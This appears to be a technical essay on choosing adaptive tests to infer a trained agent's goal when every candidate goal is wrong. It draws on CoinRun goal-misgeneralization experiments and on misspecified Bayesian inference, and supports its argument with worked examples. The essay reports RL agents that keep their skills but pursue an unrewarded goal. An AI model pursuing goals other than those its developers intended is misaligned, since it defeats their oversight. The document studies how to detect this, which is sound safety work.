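# Adaptive tests of a system's goals when the true goal is not among the candidates

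## Choosing tests to tell candidate goals apart

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what goal a trained system is pursuing from its behaviour. An experimenter writes down some possible goals, finds a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour, puts the system in it and records what happens. Choosing which situation to test next is a special case of experimental design, which statisticians have studied since the 1950s. The usual method is adaptive, meaning that after each result the experimenter runs the experiment that should best separate the remaining hypotheses. This works well when one of the hypotheses is true. It is much less clear what happens when all of them are false, which is probably the normal case for the goals of trained networks.

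A candidate goal is a hypothesis about what the system pursues, precise enough to give a probability for each behaviour in each test. A test is a situation the experimenter puts the system in, with the behaviour recorded (statisticians call the situation a design). The candidates together make up the hypothesis set, which is well specified, or realizable, if it contains the true goal and misspecified if it doesn't.

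### Why training leaves the goal open

The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent that learns the game by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with the reward as feedback) becomes very good at reaching both the coin and the right-hand end of the level, because the coin is always there.

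Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the goal of reaching a coin from the goal of reaching the end of a level. They trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the system keeps its skills in the new situation but appears to use them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

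Behaviour in the training levels could not have shown beforehand which goal the agent had learned, since "fetch the coin" and "get to the right end" lead to the same behaviour in every one of them. Langosco and colleagues relate this to a distinction that Amin and Singh drew for the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Some reward functions make the same course of action best in every situation, as when one is simply double the other, so no test could tell them apart. Other reward functions agree only in the situations that happened to come up. The two goals here agree because the level designers put the coin at the right end, so it is worth testing the agent in new situations that could separate them.

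Surprisingly little variety in training is needed to close this gap. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But these remedies depend on someone already suspecting that the coin's position matters, so they don't address correlations that nobody has thought of.

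CoinRun also had a third explanation, "go to the wall", which fits the training levels because the coin lay beside a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". Most people testing goals by hand would do the same: think of two explanations, find a situation where they predict different behaviour, and observe what the system does.

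### The adaptive loop

The formal version does the same thing numerically. The experimenter first lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior probability. Equal priors are common when there is no reason to think one candidate more likely than another.

Each candidate must then give a probability for each possible behaviour in every test the experimenter could run. This requires both a goal and a model of competence, meaning how reliably the system acts on that goal, and either can be wrong. Langosco and colleagues mention a popular choice, the maximum entropy model, under which the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with the reward it would collect. Under this model, a system whose goal is the coin will usually go to the coin, but not always.

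The experimenter uses the predictions to score every available test by how well it should separate the candidates, runs the test with the highest score, and updates the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' rule. A candidate's new probability is its old probability times the probability it gave to the behaviour that occurred, divided by the sum of that product over all the candidates. These new probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next round. The experimenter repeats these steps until one candidate has nearly all the probability or the budget runs out.

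*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, calls this the traditional approach and judges it usually more effective than fixing all the tests in advance, since each choice can draw on earlier results. The review also points out that the approach is greedy. It looks only one test ahead, so it can miss a test that teaches little by itself but may set up a very informative one later. Newer methods plan the whole sequence, but they compute a plan's value from the same candidates, so planning ahead doesn't protect against a list that lacks the true goal.

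### Scoring a test

The most common score is the expected information gain (EIG), which is how much a test would reduce uncertainty about the candidates, on average, if one of them were true. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) describe it as the dominant criterion in many fields, especially the behavioural sciences.

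Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, measured in bits. For a yes/no question with probability q of "yes" it is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is 1 bit when q = 0.5 and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose candidate i has probability pᵢ and predicts "yes" with probability qᵢ. The general formula that Rainforth and colleagues give then reduces to

EIG = h(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) − [p₁h(q₁) + p₂h(q₂) + …]

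The first term is how unsure the experimenter is about the result. The bracketed term is how unsure they would still be, on average, if they knew which candidate was right. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the goal, and only this part makes the result informative about it. A test whose result is a toss-up under every candidate therefore has an EIG of zero, even though its result is very unpredictable.

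A second quantity will be needed throughout, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another. If behaviour y really occurs with probability f(y), and a candidate gives it probability m(y), then

D(f ‖ m) = Σ f(y) log₂ [f(y) / m(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible behaviours. The value is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetrical: it matters which distribution generates the data.

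EIG is the average KL divergence between each candidate's prediction and the pooled prediction of the whole set, so a high score means that the candidates disagree. This is why machine learning researchers know EIG as "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", as Rainforth and colleagues note. Disagreement sampling is a cruder method in which the experimenter computes no entropies and picks the test on which the surviving candidates' predictions differ most. The two methods often select the same test, but not always. With equal priors, if two candidates give a "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their predictions differ by 0.2 and the EIG is 0.029 bits. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.21 also differ by 0.2, but the EIG is 0.089 bits, because a "yes" would be strong evidence against the candidate that gave it a probability of only 0.01.

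### Closed, complete and open

EIG is an average over the possible results of a test that has not yet been run, weighted by probabilities that come from the candidates. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, note that Bayesian design traditionally takes the average under the same model that will later be fitted to the data. EIG therefore measures how much a test is expected to show about which candidate is right, assuming that one of them is.

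Bernardo and Smith (1994) classified model comparison problems by how the true model relates to the list of candidate models, which they called M. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) adopts their definitions. A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the list but the analyst doesn't know which one it is. It is M-complete if the true model is not on the list but the analyst still uses the list because it is easier to compute with or explain. It is M-open if the analyst knows the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down for lack of time, expertise or computing power.

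Some true model presumably always exists, which can blur the line between M-complete and M-open problems. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) draws a more usable line, based on whether the analyst has formulated a model they actually believe. Someone who had a full mechanistic account of the CoinRun agent, and used "coin" and "right end" only as shorthand, would have an M-complete problem. Nobody has such an account, so the problem is M-open.

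A list of candidate goals for a trained network can be M-closed in a toy setting. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a small grid where the candidates are "reach this square", one for each accessible square. An agent that heads for the wrong square is still pursuing a goal on the list. Outside such settings, they concede, it is hard even to define a useful prior over goals. The list can also be closed when the question is what the designers wanted, because the designers know. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm that generated two candidate rewards from unlabelled CoinRun levels, roughly "coin" and "right end", and proposed that a person pick the intended one by looking at two pictures. With the right candidate selected, their agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, though this figure deserves some caution because the algorithm is proprietary and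 the company that owns it wrote the paper. One bit of feedback was enough because the intended goal was one of the two candidates. Nobody can give that feedback when the question is which goal a finished network is actually pursuing, because nobody already knows the answer.

The networks' behaviour in these experiments does not look like the pursuit of a goal from a list of candidates. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues separately examined the part of the agent that chooses actions (the actor) and the part that estimates how well things are going (the critic). The critic assigned the highest value to standing at the wall, but the actor, trained alongside it, went through the wall and kept moving right. It is unclear which of these shows the system's goal. In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out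 of its way to collect all of them, and occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues summarise this behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The description is fair, but an experimenter would hardly have written it down before seeing the behaviour.

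Even "move right" does not fit the agent's behavior perfectly. An agent that cannot see the coin will still sometimes reach it by chance. Langosco and colleagues computed how often such an agent would run past the coin, and their agent, trained with the coin always at the end, did so less often. Armstrong and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the experiment. An ordinary trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, against 55.50% for a crude policy of always heading right. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and in the episodes they show, it ignores a coin in plain view. They may well be right, but a weak preference for the coin combined with a strong preference for moving right would also produce a gap like this, and neither "coin" nor "right end" describes that combination.

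It seems right to call the problem "probably M-open", where the "probably" depends on how rich a list of candidate goals the experimenter can write. A reasonable objection is that anyone with the network's weights can compute exactly what it will do in any situation by running it, so in that sense its true model is already written down. But running the network shows its behaviour in only one situation at a time, and the weights are not a goal. To extend the list, the experimenter would need another hypothesis of the same kind as the others, one that predicts behaviour in situations not yet tried, and the weights do not supply it.

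Whether the true goal is among the candidates affects what the posterior means. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, reports Bernardo and Smith's view that it makes no sense to assign probabilities to models outside the M-closed case. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes this tension as the main objection to averaging models when the true one is known to be missing, but also describes the M-open setting as the more realistic one for economics. Sloman and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the posterior as the probability that a candidate is the best-fitting one, meaning the member of the set with the smallest average KL divergence from the truth. This probability makes sense even when every candidate is false. However, it depends on the target distribution, which can be ignored in the M-closed case. This is the mix of situations in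 which the conclusion about the goal is meant to hold, and the KL divergence is averaged over it.

### A running example

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for convenience, an agent has learned a CoinRun-like game in which the coin, the right end of the level and a patch of bright wall texture always appeared together. The experimenter considers two candidate goals, "coin" and "right end", and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. The agent actually heads for the texture. This is not far-fetched, because when Langosco and colleagues looked at which parts of the picture raised the critic's estimates, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The table gives the probability of a "yes" in each of the three available tests.

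| Test | Question | Coin | Right end | Truth | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin at left, texture at right | Does it go right? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.531 |
| B: coin and end both at right, texture removed | Does it go right? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C: coin and texture on a detour | Does it take the detour? | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.191 |

The EIG values don't depend on the "truth" column, which the experimenter never sees. For test A, the pooled prediction is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each candidate's own prediction has an entropy of h(0.1) = h(0.9) = 0.469, so the EIG is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. For test C, the pooled prediction is 0.55, with an entropy of 0.993. The candidates' own entropies are 0.722 and 0.881, which average 0.802, so the EIG is 0.191. For test B, the pooled prediction is 0.9, the same as each candidate's, so the EIG is 0. Disagreement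 sampling also ranks the tests A, C, B, with gaps of 0.8, 0.5 and 0 between the candidates' predictions.

So the experimenter runs test A. The agent goes right with probability 0.7, and when it does, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "right end" from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. This is a large increase from a single observation, given that the agent does not care about the right end. With the new probabilities, the EIG falls to 0.211 bits for test A and 0.069 bits for test C, so A again has the highest EIG.

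The KL divergences measure how far each candidate's predictions are from the truth. On test A, the divergence is 1.49 bits for "coin" and only 0.22 for "right end", so "right end" seems to describe the agent fairly well. On test B, it is 1.97 bits for both, since they give a 90% chance to an outcome that happens 20% of the time. But because the two candidates make the same prediction on test B, its EIG is zero at every posterior, and an experimenter who follows the rule never runs it.

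## Which wrong goal the evidence ends up favouring

Neither "coin" nor "right end" is the agent's goal, but Bayes' rule still divides all the probability between them. This division is easiest to understand when the tests come in fixed proportions that don't depend on earlier results, for example only test A, or three runs of C for every run of A. The analysis of adaptive experiments, where the mix of tests changes with the posterior, builds on this case.

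### The drift of the log-odds

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values as data accumulate, even when the model is incorrect. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models* (Bunke and Milhaud, 1998) proved a stronger version and identified the set as the values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. So if a longer list of candidate goals still omits the true one, the evidence still ends up favouring the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

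With two candidates the argument takes only a few lines. Let m₁(y) and m₂(y) be the probabilities they give to behaviour y. After n results, Bayes' rule gives

log₂(odds of 1 against 2) = log₂(prior odds) + Σᵢ log₂ [m₁(yᵢ) / m₂(yᵢ)]

so each result adds one term. With f(y) again the true probability of y, the average size of a term is

Σ f(y) log₂ [m₁(y) / m₂(y)] = D(f ‖ m₂) − D(f ‖ m₁)

The terms that involve only f cancel when one divergence is subtracted from the other. If the results are independent, then by the law of large numbers the log-odds in favour of the candidate with the smaller divergence grow in the long run by an average of this difference per test, so the odds grow exponentially. With several kinds of test, each divergence is an average over the mix. The candidate with the smaller average divergence therefore ends up with nearly all the probability, provided that both candidates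 started with some and neither gave zero probability to a behaviour that occurs.

How fast the evidence separates two candidates depends only on the difference between their divergences from the truth. Candidates 0.22 and 1.49 bits from the truth separate exactly as fast as candidates 10.22 and 11.49 bits from it. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the effect of a wrong model generally stays as more results come in, whereas the influence of a badly chosen prior fades.

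### Near-certainty after ten runs

On test A, each "right" multiplies the odds for "right end" by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each "left" divides them by 9. The agent goes right 70% of the time, so a typical set of ten runs has seven rights and three lefts. The odds are then 9⁷ / 9³ = 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, and the posterior for "right end" is 0.9998.

The experimenter could also check the prediction of "right end" directly. If the agent went right with the predicted probability of 0.9, it would go right seven or fewer times in ten runs with probability about 0.07 (the p-value). This is weak evidence against "right end" and no evidence for it. The odds are huge because they compare "right end" with "coin", under which the probability of going right seven or more times is about nine in a million.

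With more runs, the odds in favour of "right end" grow while the p-value for its own prediction shrinks. Seventy rights in a hundred runs give odds of 9⁴⁰, about 10³⁸ to 1, for "right end", but a p-value of about 2 in 100 million for its prediction. The experimenter becomes practically certain of "right end" even though the same results show that its prediction is false. The posterior can't show that the prediction failed, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the results under the candidates, which removes the information about how small that total was.

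The evidence even makes the experimenter's predictions worse. Before the first run, the pooled prediction for test A was 0.5, which is 0.119 bits from the true probability of 0.7. The prediction from "right end" alone is 0.9, which is 0.222 bits away. A posterior of 0.75 for "right end" would have matched the true probability, since 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7, but the posterior rises past 0.75. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) observes that ordinary posteriors usually concentrate around a single member of the model set, even when the set is misspecified, and proposes an alternative that adapts to misspecification.

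### A different mix, a different winner

Test A favours "right end" by 1.490 − 0.222 = 1.268 bits a run. On test C, the divergence is 0.041 bits for "coin" and 0.489 for "right end", so C favours "coin" by 0.448 bits a run. If A makes up a share a of the runs and C the rest, the drift towards "right end" is

1.268a − 0.448(1 − a)

which is zero at a = 0.26. An experimenter who runs A half the time will become nearly certain of "right end". One who runs it a tenth of the time will become nearly certain of "coin". They are studying the same agent, and neither has made a mistake in recording the results or applying Bayes' rule.

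This could not happen if one of the candidates were true. The true candidate has a divergence of zero on every test, so no mix of tests can give another candidate a lead over it. Sloman and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a model to data from the curve y = x². If the model has the right shape, it generalizes well even from samples that cover only part of the range. If it is a straight line through the origin, there is no true slope to find, and the fit depends on where the samples lie. The least-squares slope is 0.75 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1.61 when x is spread evenly between 1 and 2.

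*Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) describes the posterior of a wrong model as being about the parameter values that minimise KL divergence at the tests actually used, so those values depend on the design. Economists meet the same problem with data they did not choose. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) considers a logit model, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, that cannot match the observed frequency of "yes" at every value of its input. One common way of fitting it gives most weight to the values that occur most often. If most of the records are of ordinary situations, the model would then fit those best, even if its predictions for rare situations are poor.

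Which wrong goal wins also depends on the competence model. As Jewson points out, the penalty for a surprising result grows without limit as the probability that the candidate gave to the result approaches zero, so a few surprises can outweigh many successes. Suppose the experimenter thought the agent more reliable, so that "coin" predicted the detour in test C with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8. The agent still takes the detour 70% of the time, which is far from the 30% that "right end" predicts. But the divergence for "coin" rises to 1.122 bits, and test C now favours "right end" by 0.633 bits a run. Changing only the assumption about competence therefore makes "coin" lose on both tests.

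### When the candidates are equally wrong

At the break-even mix there is no drift, but the posterior usually still moves away from one half. The log-odds follow a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of runs. A distance of 6.6 bits in either direction is enough to put the posterior above 0.99 or below 0.01. With 26 runs of A and 74 of C, the average drift almost cancels, but in about three-quarters of such experiments the posterior for one of the candidates ends up above 0.99, and the two candidates are almost equally likely to be the one favoured.

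*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) works through the simplest case, in which a fair coin is tossed repeatedly to compare two models that put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. By symmetry, the data contain no information in favour of either model. Yet the chance that a given model's posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 is only 27% after 1,000 tosses, 9% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. In the limit, that posterior probability is 0 in half of all datasets and 1 in the other half.

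Berk had already warned that several values can tie for the best fit and that the posterior then need not converge. Bunke and Milhaud constructed an example with two equally good values. In a large sample, the posterior lies close to one or the other, each with probability about one half, and it keeps moving between them as the sample grows. Its mean moves over the whole interval between the two values, although only the endpoints fit best.

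Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause much the same trouble for a long time. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 0.4 model with a 0.42 model, the new model was the less wrong of the two and was bound to win eventually. After 1,000 tosses, though, the worse model still had a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this was above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. It did not happen when both models erred in the same direction, with 0.4 and 0.42 as the models of a fair coin. The dangerous case is a pair of models that err in opposite directions, as "coin" and "right end" do on test A.

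Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods in phylogenetics, the study of how species are related, often give a family tree a probability of nearly 100%, sometimes even for conflicting trees inferred from the same data under different assumptions. They simulated DNA sequences for four species, with some sites evolving faster than others, and analysed them with a model that assumes a single rate. In one simulation the species were related by a star tree, in which no two species are closer to each other than to the rest, but the analysis allowed only the three trees that group them into pairs, all equally wrong. In 97% of the largest datasets, one of these three trees had a posterior probability above 99%.

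In a second simulation, the model of evolution was still false, but the correct tree was among the options and so was less wrong than the others. A wrong tree received more than 99% probability in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 sites, 16.6% with 10,000, 9.7% with 100,000 and none with a million. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites therefore made a confident error more than four times as likely.

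These simulations show that misspecification can produce spurious certainty. It is harder to show that misspecification explains the certainty in published trees, because nobody knows the true trees. Another explanation is that neighbouring sites in a gene do not evolve independently, so the analysis counts the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu doubt this, because DNA that doesn't code for proteins gives more extreme probabilities, even though its sites should be more independent. Their argument seems reasonable, but both causes could still contribute.

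Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in two well-known applications. The first compared nine versions of a macroeconomic model, one of which had a published posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times to approximate fresh data. In 35% of the resampled datasets, one version got a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same version, and five different ones did so at least once. The second application used brain scans of people listening to speech to ask which of three regions receives the sound first. The analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00, yet a noticeable share of the resampled datasets conclusively supported another. The resampling shows that a probability of 0.99 or 1.00 was a poor guide to what a repetition of the study would find, though it cannot show which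 answer is right.

For linear regression, they also derived how much the log-odds vary from one dataset to the next. The variance is larger when the two models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when both underestimate the noise in the data. The formula does not directly include how wrong the models are, although very wrong models have more room to differ from each other. This is a problem for goal inference because an experimenter usually starts with a few sharply different candidates, and EIG selects tests on which their predictions are far apart. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, propose averaging the posterior over many resampled datasets, which makes the result more reproducible but slightly more cautious when one of the models is true.

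### What the best-fitting candidate is good for

If the mix of tests is fixed and a single candidate fits best, the theory guarantees that enough data will identify that candidate. As measured by KL divergence, it predicts behaviour over the mix better than any other candidate on the list. An experimenter who wants to forecast what the agent will do in more levels like those in test A, and is choosing between "coin" and "right end", should therefore use "right end". The comparison also shows that the coin's position is a poor guide to where the agent goes in those levels.

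The guarantee does not specify how much data is enough, and the posterior is an unreliable sign that there is enough. The same is true when the candidates form a continuum, such as every possible strength of preference between the coin and the right end. The posterior then narrows around the best-fitting value, but Jewson notes that its intervals are no longer confidence sets, so an interval with 95% of the posterior probability need not contain the best-fitting value in 95% of repeated experiments.

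The case for using the best-fitting candidate is much weaker when the aim is to find out what the agent is really after. Andrews and colleagues ask when someone who cares about a true quantity, such as the effect of a policy, should act on the best-fitting value from a wrong model. In the class of problems they study, this is justified only for someone who believes beforehand that the misspecification is negligible and, even after the data show the model to be badly wrong, still believes the misspecification is as small as the data allow. Small changes to those beliefs remove the justification. They suggest intervals around the best-fitting value that widen as the model fits worse. By contrast, the posterior probability of "right end" moved closer to 1 between ten and a hundred runs of test A, even though the evidence against its prediction went from weak to overwhelming.

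## How the tests chosen change the answer

An adaptive experimenter chooses each test using the current posterior, so the mix of tests isn't fixed in advance. In the running example, however, test A has the highest EIG at every posterior, so the experimenter runs only A, and "right end" wins. Test C is less informative because it is in effect a noisier version of A. Suppose someone ran A and then reported "detour" with probability 0.8625 if the agent went left and 0.2375 if it went right. Under each candidate, that report would be as probable as a detour in C.

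The most informative test often depends on which candidate goal is ahead. The mix of tests determines which wrong goal fits best, so an early lead can affect the final result by changing which tests are run.

### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Economists have studied this feedback in people and firms that act on a wrong model. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, and the comment has no effect. But the instructor ignores regression to the mean and assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the comment and some noise.

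If the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises below-average ones, results tend to fall after praise and rise after criticism. The best-fitting belief is then that praise harms and criticism helps. An instructor who believes this has a reason to criticise slightly above-average performances too, which changes the data again. In the example, insincere comments carry a penalty, which limits this extra criticism. The process can settle only where the comments are the best ones given the belief and the belief is the best fit to the results of those comments.

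Esponda and Pouzo call such a resting point a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The learner's belief must put all its probability on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the situations that the learner's actions bring about. Those actions must be optimal given that belief. They prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They don't prove that it converges, and an equilibrium belief can be far from the truth.

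In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) prove that the posterior eventually concentrates on models that fit nearly as well as possible, given how often the learner has taken each action so far. Their learners act for a payoff, whereas an experimenter wants information, but the result holds for any rule that picks an action from the current belief, including maximising expected information gain (EIG). If two models fit almost equally well at the current mix of actions, the theorem does not determine how the posterior divides between them.

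There can be several equilibria, and a learner may be unable to end up at some of them. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that when several models tie for the best fit, a long-run action must be optimal under every belief about which of them is right, because the learner's beliefs keep moving among them. It also shows that if an action is strictly the best under all those beliefs, some starting beliefs make the learner settle on it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A learner who starts close enough to such a wrong belief will therefore probably stay there.

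### Three regimes

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what can happen when a learner has two models and two actions. The learner uses Thompson sampling, a method for collecting reward while learning. At each step it draws one model at random according to the posterior probabilities, then takes the action that would earn the most if that model were true. A model with a posterior probability of 0.9 therefore determines the action 90% of the time.

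If both models recommend the same action, the learner always takes it, so the mix is fixed. Now suppose model 1 recommends action 1 and model 2 recommends action 2. Let Δ₁ be the average change in the log-odds in favour of model 1 when the learner takes action 1, and Δ₂ the same average when it takes action 2. Each is a difference between two KL divergences, as with fixed tests.

| Regime | Condition | Posterior in the long run |
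|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Δ₁ > 0 > Δ₂ | Goes to one model or the other, depending on the prior and on chance |
| Uniform dominance | Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same sign | Goes to the model that both actions favour |
| Self-defeating | Δ₁ < 0 < Δ₂ | Never settles |

In the self-confirming regime, each model does better than its rival on data from its own recommended action, so a lead tends to grow. In the self-defeating regime, each model does worse on that data, so a lead tends to shrink, and the posterior keeps moving over the whole range between 0 and 1 however much data the learner collects. If one of the models is true and both actions can separate them, the true model does better under either action, so only uniform dominance is possible.

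Dai and colleagues apply this to a firm that chooses between a high and a low price. Its two models disagree about how large demand is but share a wrong assumption about how strongly customers react to price. If both underestimate the reaction, then at the high price the firm may sell less than either model predicts, which favours the low-demand model and its low price. At the low price it may sell more than either predicts, which favours the high-demand model and its high price. For an intermediate range of true demand, the firm keeps switching between the prices forever. If both models overestimate the reaction, this can't happen, but the firm may settle permanently on either price. Candidate goals can share an error in the same way, because the experimenter usually gives them all the same competence model.

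The cycling also depends on having only a few models. Dai and colleagues point out that the same error about customers' reactions leads to a stable equilibrium if the firm considers a continuous range of demand levels and simply maximises expected payoff. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) also prove convergence in some settings with continuous states and actions, when a single number summarises the learner's beliefs. If the evidence from each action moves the log-odds in a random direction, the probability that m models can all balance one another is 2^(1−m), about 0.2% for ten models. Dai and colleagues therefore expect most models on a long finite list to drop out, though the last few may keep alternating.

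### Cycles and the value of information

Nyarko (1991), *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, had already described a seller whose beliefs never settle. The seller chooses between two prices based only on immediate profit. Demand responds weakly to price when the price is low and strongly when it is high, but the seller assumes the response is equally strong everywhere. At the low price, customers seem not to mind paying more, so the seller raises the price. At the high price, they seem to mind a lot, so the seller lowers it again.

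Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, add a middle price at which both of the seller's models predict the same profit, so sales there don't change the seller's beliefs. At the high price, in their units, the first model predicts a profit of 1 and the second predicts −3. The true average is −1.3, which is closer to −3, so a seller who charges the high price because the first model favors it gets evidence for the second. Likewise, a seller who charges the low price because the second model favors it gets evidence for the first.

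The seller's long-run behavior depends on patience. A seller who cares only about immediate profit prefers the middle price whenever they assign each model a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Their belief eventually enters that range, and they then keep the middle price and stop learning. A sufficiently patient seller never uses the middle price, because finding out which model is right always seems worth some lost profit. Since neither model is right, the patient seller keeps experimenting forever.

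An experimenter who maximises EIG is like an extremely patient seller. The experimenter values only information, and so never chooses a test that can't separate the candidates while another test can. The cycle therefore can't end the way it does for the impatient seller. Otherwise, goal inference differs from all of these cases, because a candidate goal doesn't recommend a test the way a demand model recommends a price. Dai and colleagues argue that the signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂ come from the error in the models and not from the decision rule, but this doesn't settle which test the EIG rule selects when each candidate leads.

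### The same regimes under EIG

Suppose that the two candidates make the following predictions about two further tests, D and E.

| Test | Probability of success under goal 1 | Probability of success under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| E | 0.99 | 0.5 |

With equal probabilities for the two goals, both tests have an EIG of 0.279 bits. If goal 1 is ahead at 0.9, the EIG is 0.151 bits for E and 0.085 for D, so the experimenter runs E. If goal 2 is ahead, the experimenter runs D. In each case the rule picks the test on which the leading candidate is almost certain of success, because a failure there would be strong evidence against it. This looks like good scientific practice, since it exposes the favourite to refutation. (Disagreement sampling can't choose between the two tests, because the predictions differ by 0.49 on both.)

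A success on E multiplies the odds for goal 1 by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, a gain of 0.986 bits. A failure divides them by 50, a loss of 5.644 bits. The same numbers apply to goal 2 on test D. If the agent really succeeds with probability r, the leader's average gain per test is

0.986r − 5.644(1 − r)

which is zero at r = 0.85.

Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time on both tests, so that neither goal is right. Whichever goal is leading gains about 0.65 bits per test. This is the self-confirming regime, and the verdict depends heavily on early luck. The two tests start with the same EIG, so the experimenter tosses a coin to choose between them. There is then a 70% chance of seven successes in a row, which take goal 1 to a posterior of 0.99 if the coin selected E, or goal 2 if it selected D. When runs with early failures are included and each run stops at 0.99, the goal that a success on the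 first test would favour wins about three-quarters of the time.

Running E and believing goal 1 is then a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and so is running D and believing goal 2. (Every test has an EIG of zero at a posterior of exactly 1, but the experimenter's posterior never reaches 1.) Goal 1 fits the results on E well, with a KL divergence of only 0.06 bits. Its divergence on D is 0.71 bits, because it predicts success half the time and the agent succeeds 95% of the time. But the experimenter won't run D while goal 1 is ahead.

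If the agent succeeds only 70% of the time on both tests, the leader loses about 1.0 bit a test, which is the self-defeating regime. A first failure on E raises the probability of goal 2 from 0.5 to 0.98, and the experimenter switches to D. A success there raises it to 0.99, but the next failure removes almost all of goal 2's lead. In the long run the experimenter runs D and E equally often, and at that mix the two goals fit equally well, but the posterior keeps moving instead of settling near one half. Roughly a quarter of the time, one goal or the other is at 0.99 or above. An experimenter who stops the first time this happens will reach a seemingly firm verdict after about ten tests on average, and that verdict is equally likely to be either goal.

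Uniform dominance requires a success rate above 85% on one test and below 85% on the other. If the rates are 95% on E and 70% on D, goal 1 gains an average of 0.65 bits from each run of E and 1.0 bit from each run of D. It therefore ends up favored from any starting point, even though its predictions for both tests are wrong.

### Opposite verdicts and reversals

An experimenter who repeats the procedure on the same agent could see one run end with almost all the probability on goal 1 and another with almost all of it on goal 2. A single run might also put a probability of 0.99 on one goal, then on the other, and then on the first again. Both are signs that the true goal is missing from the list of candidates.

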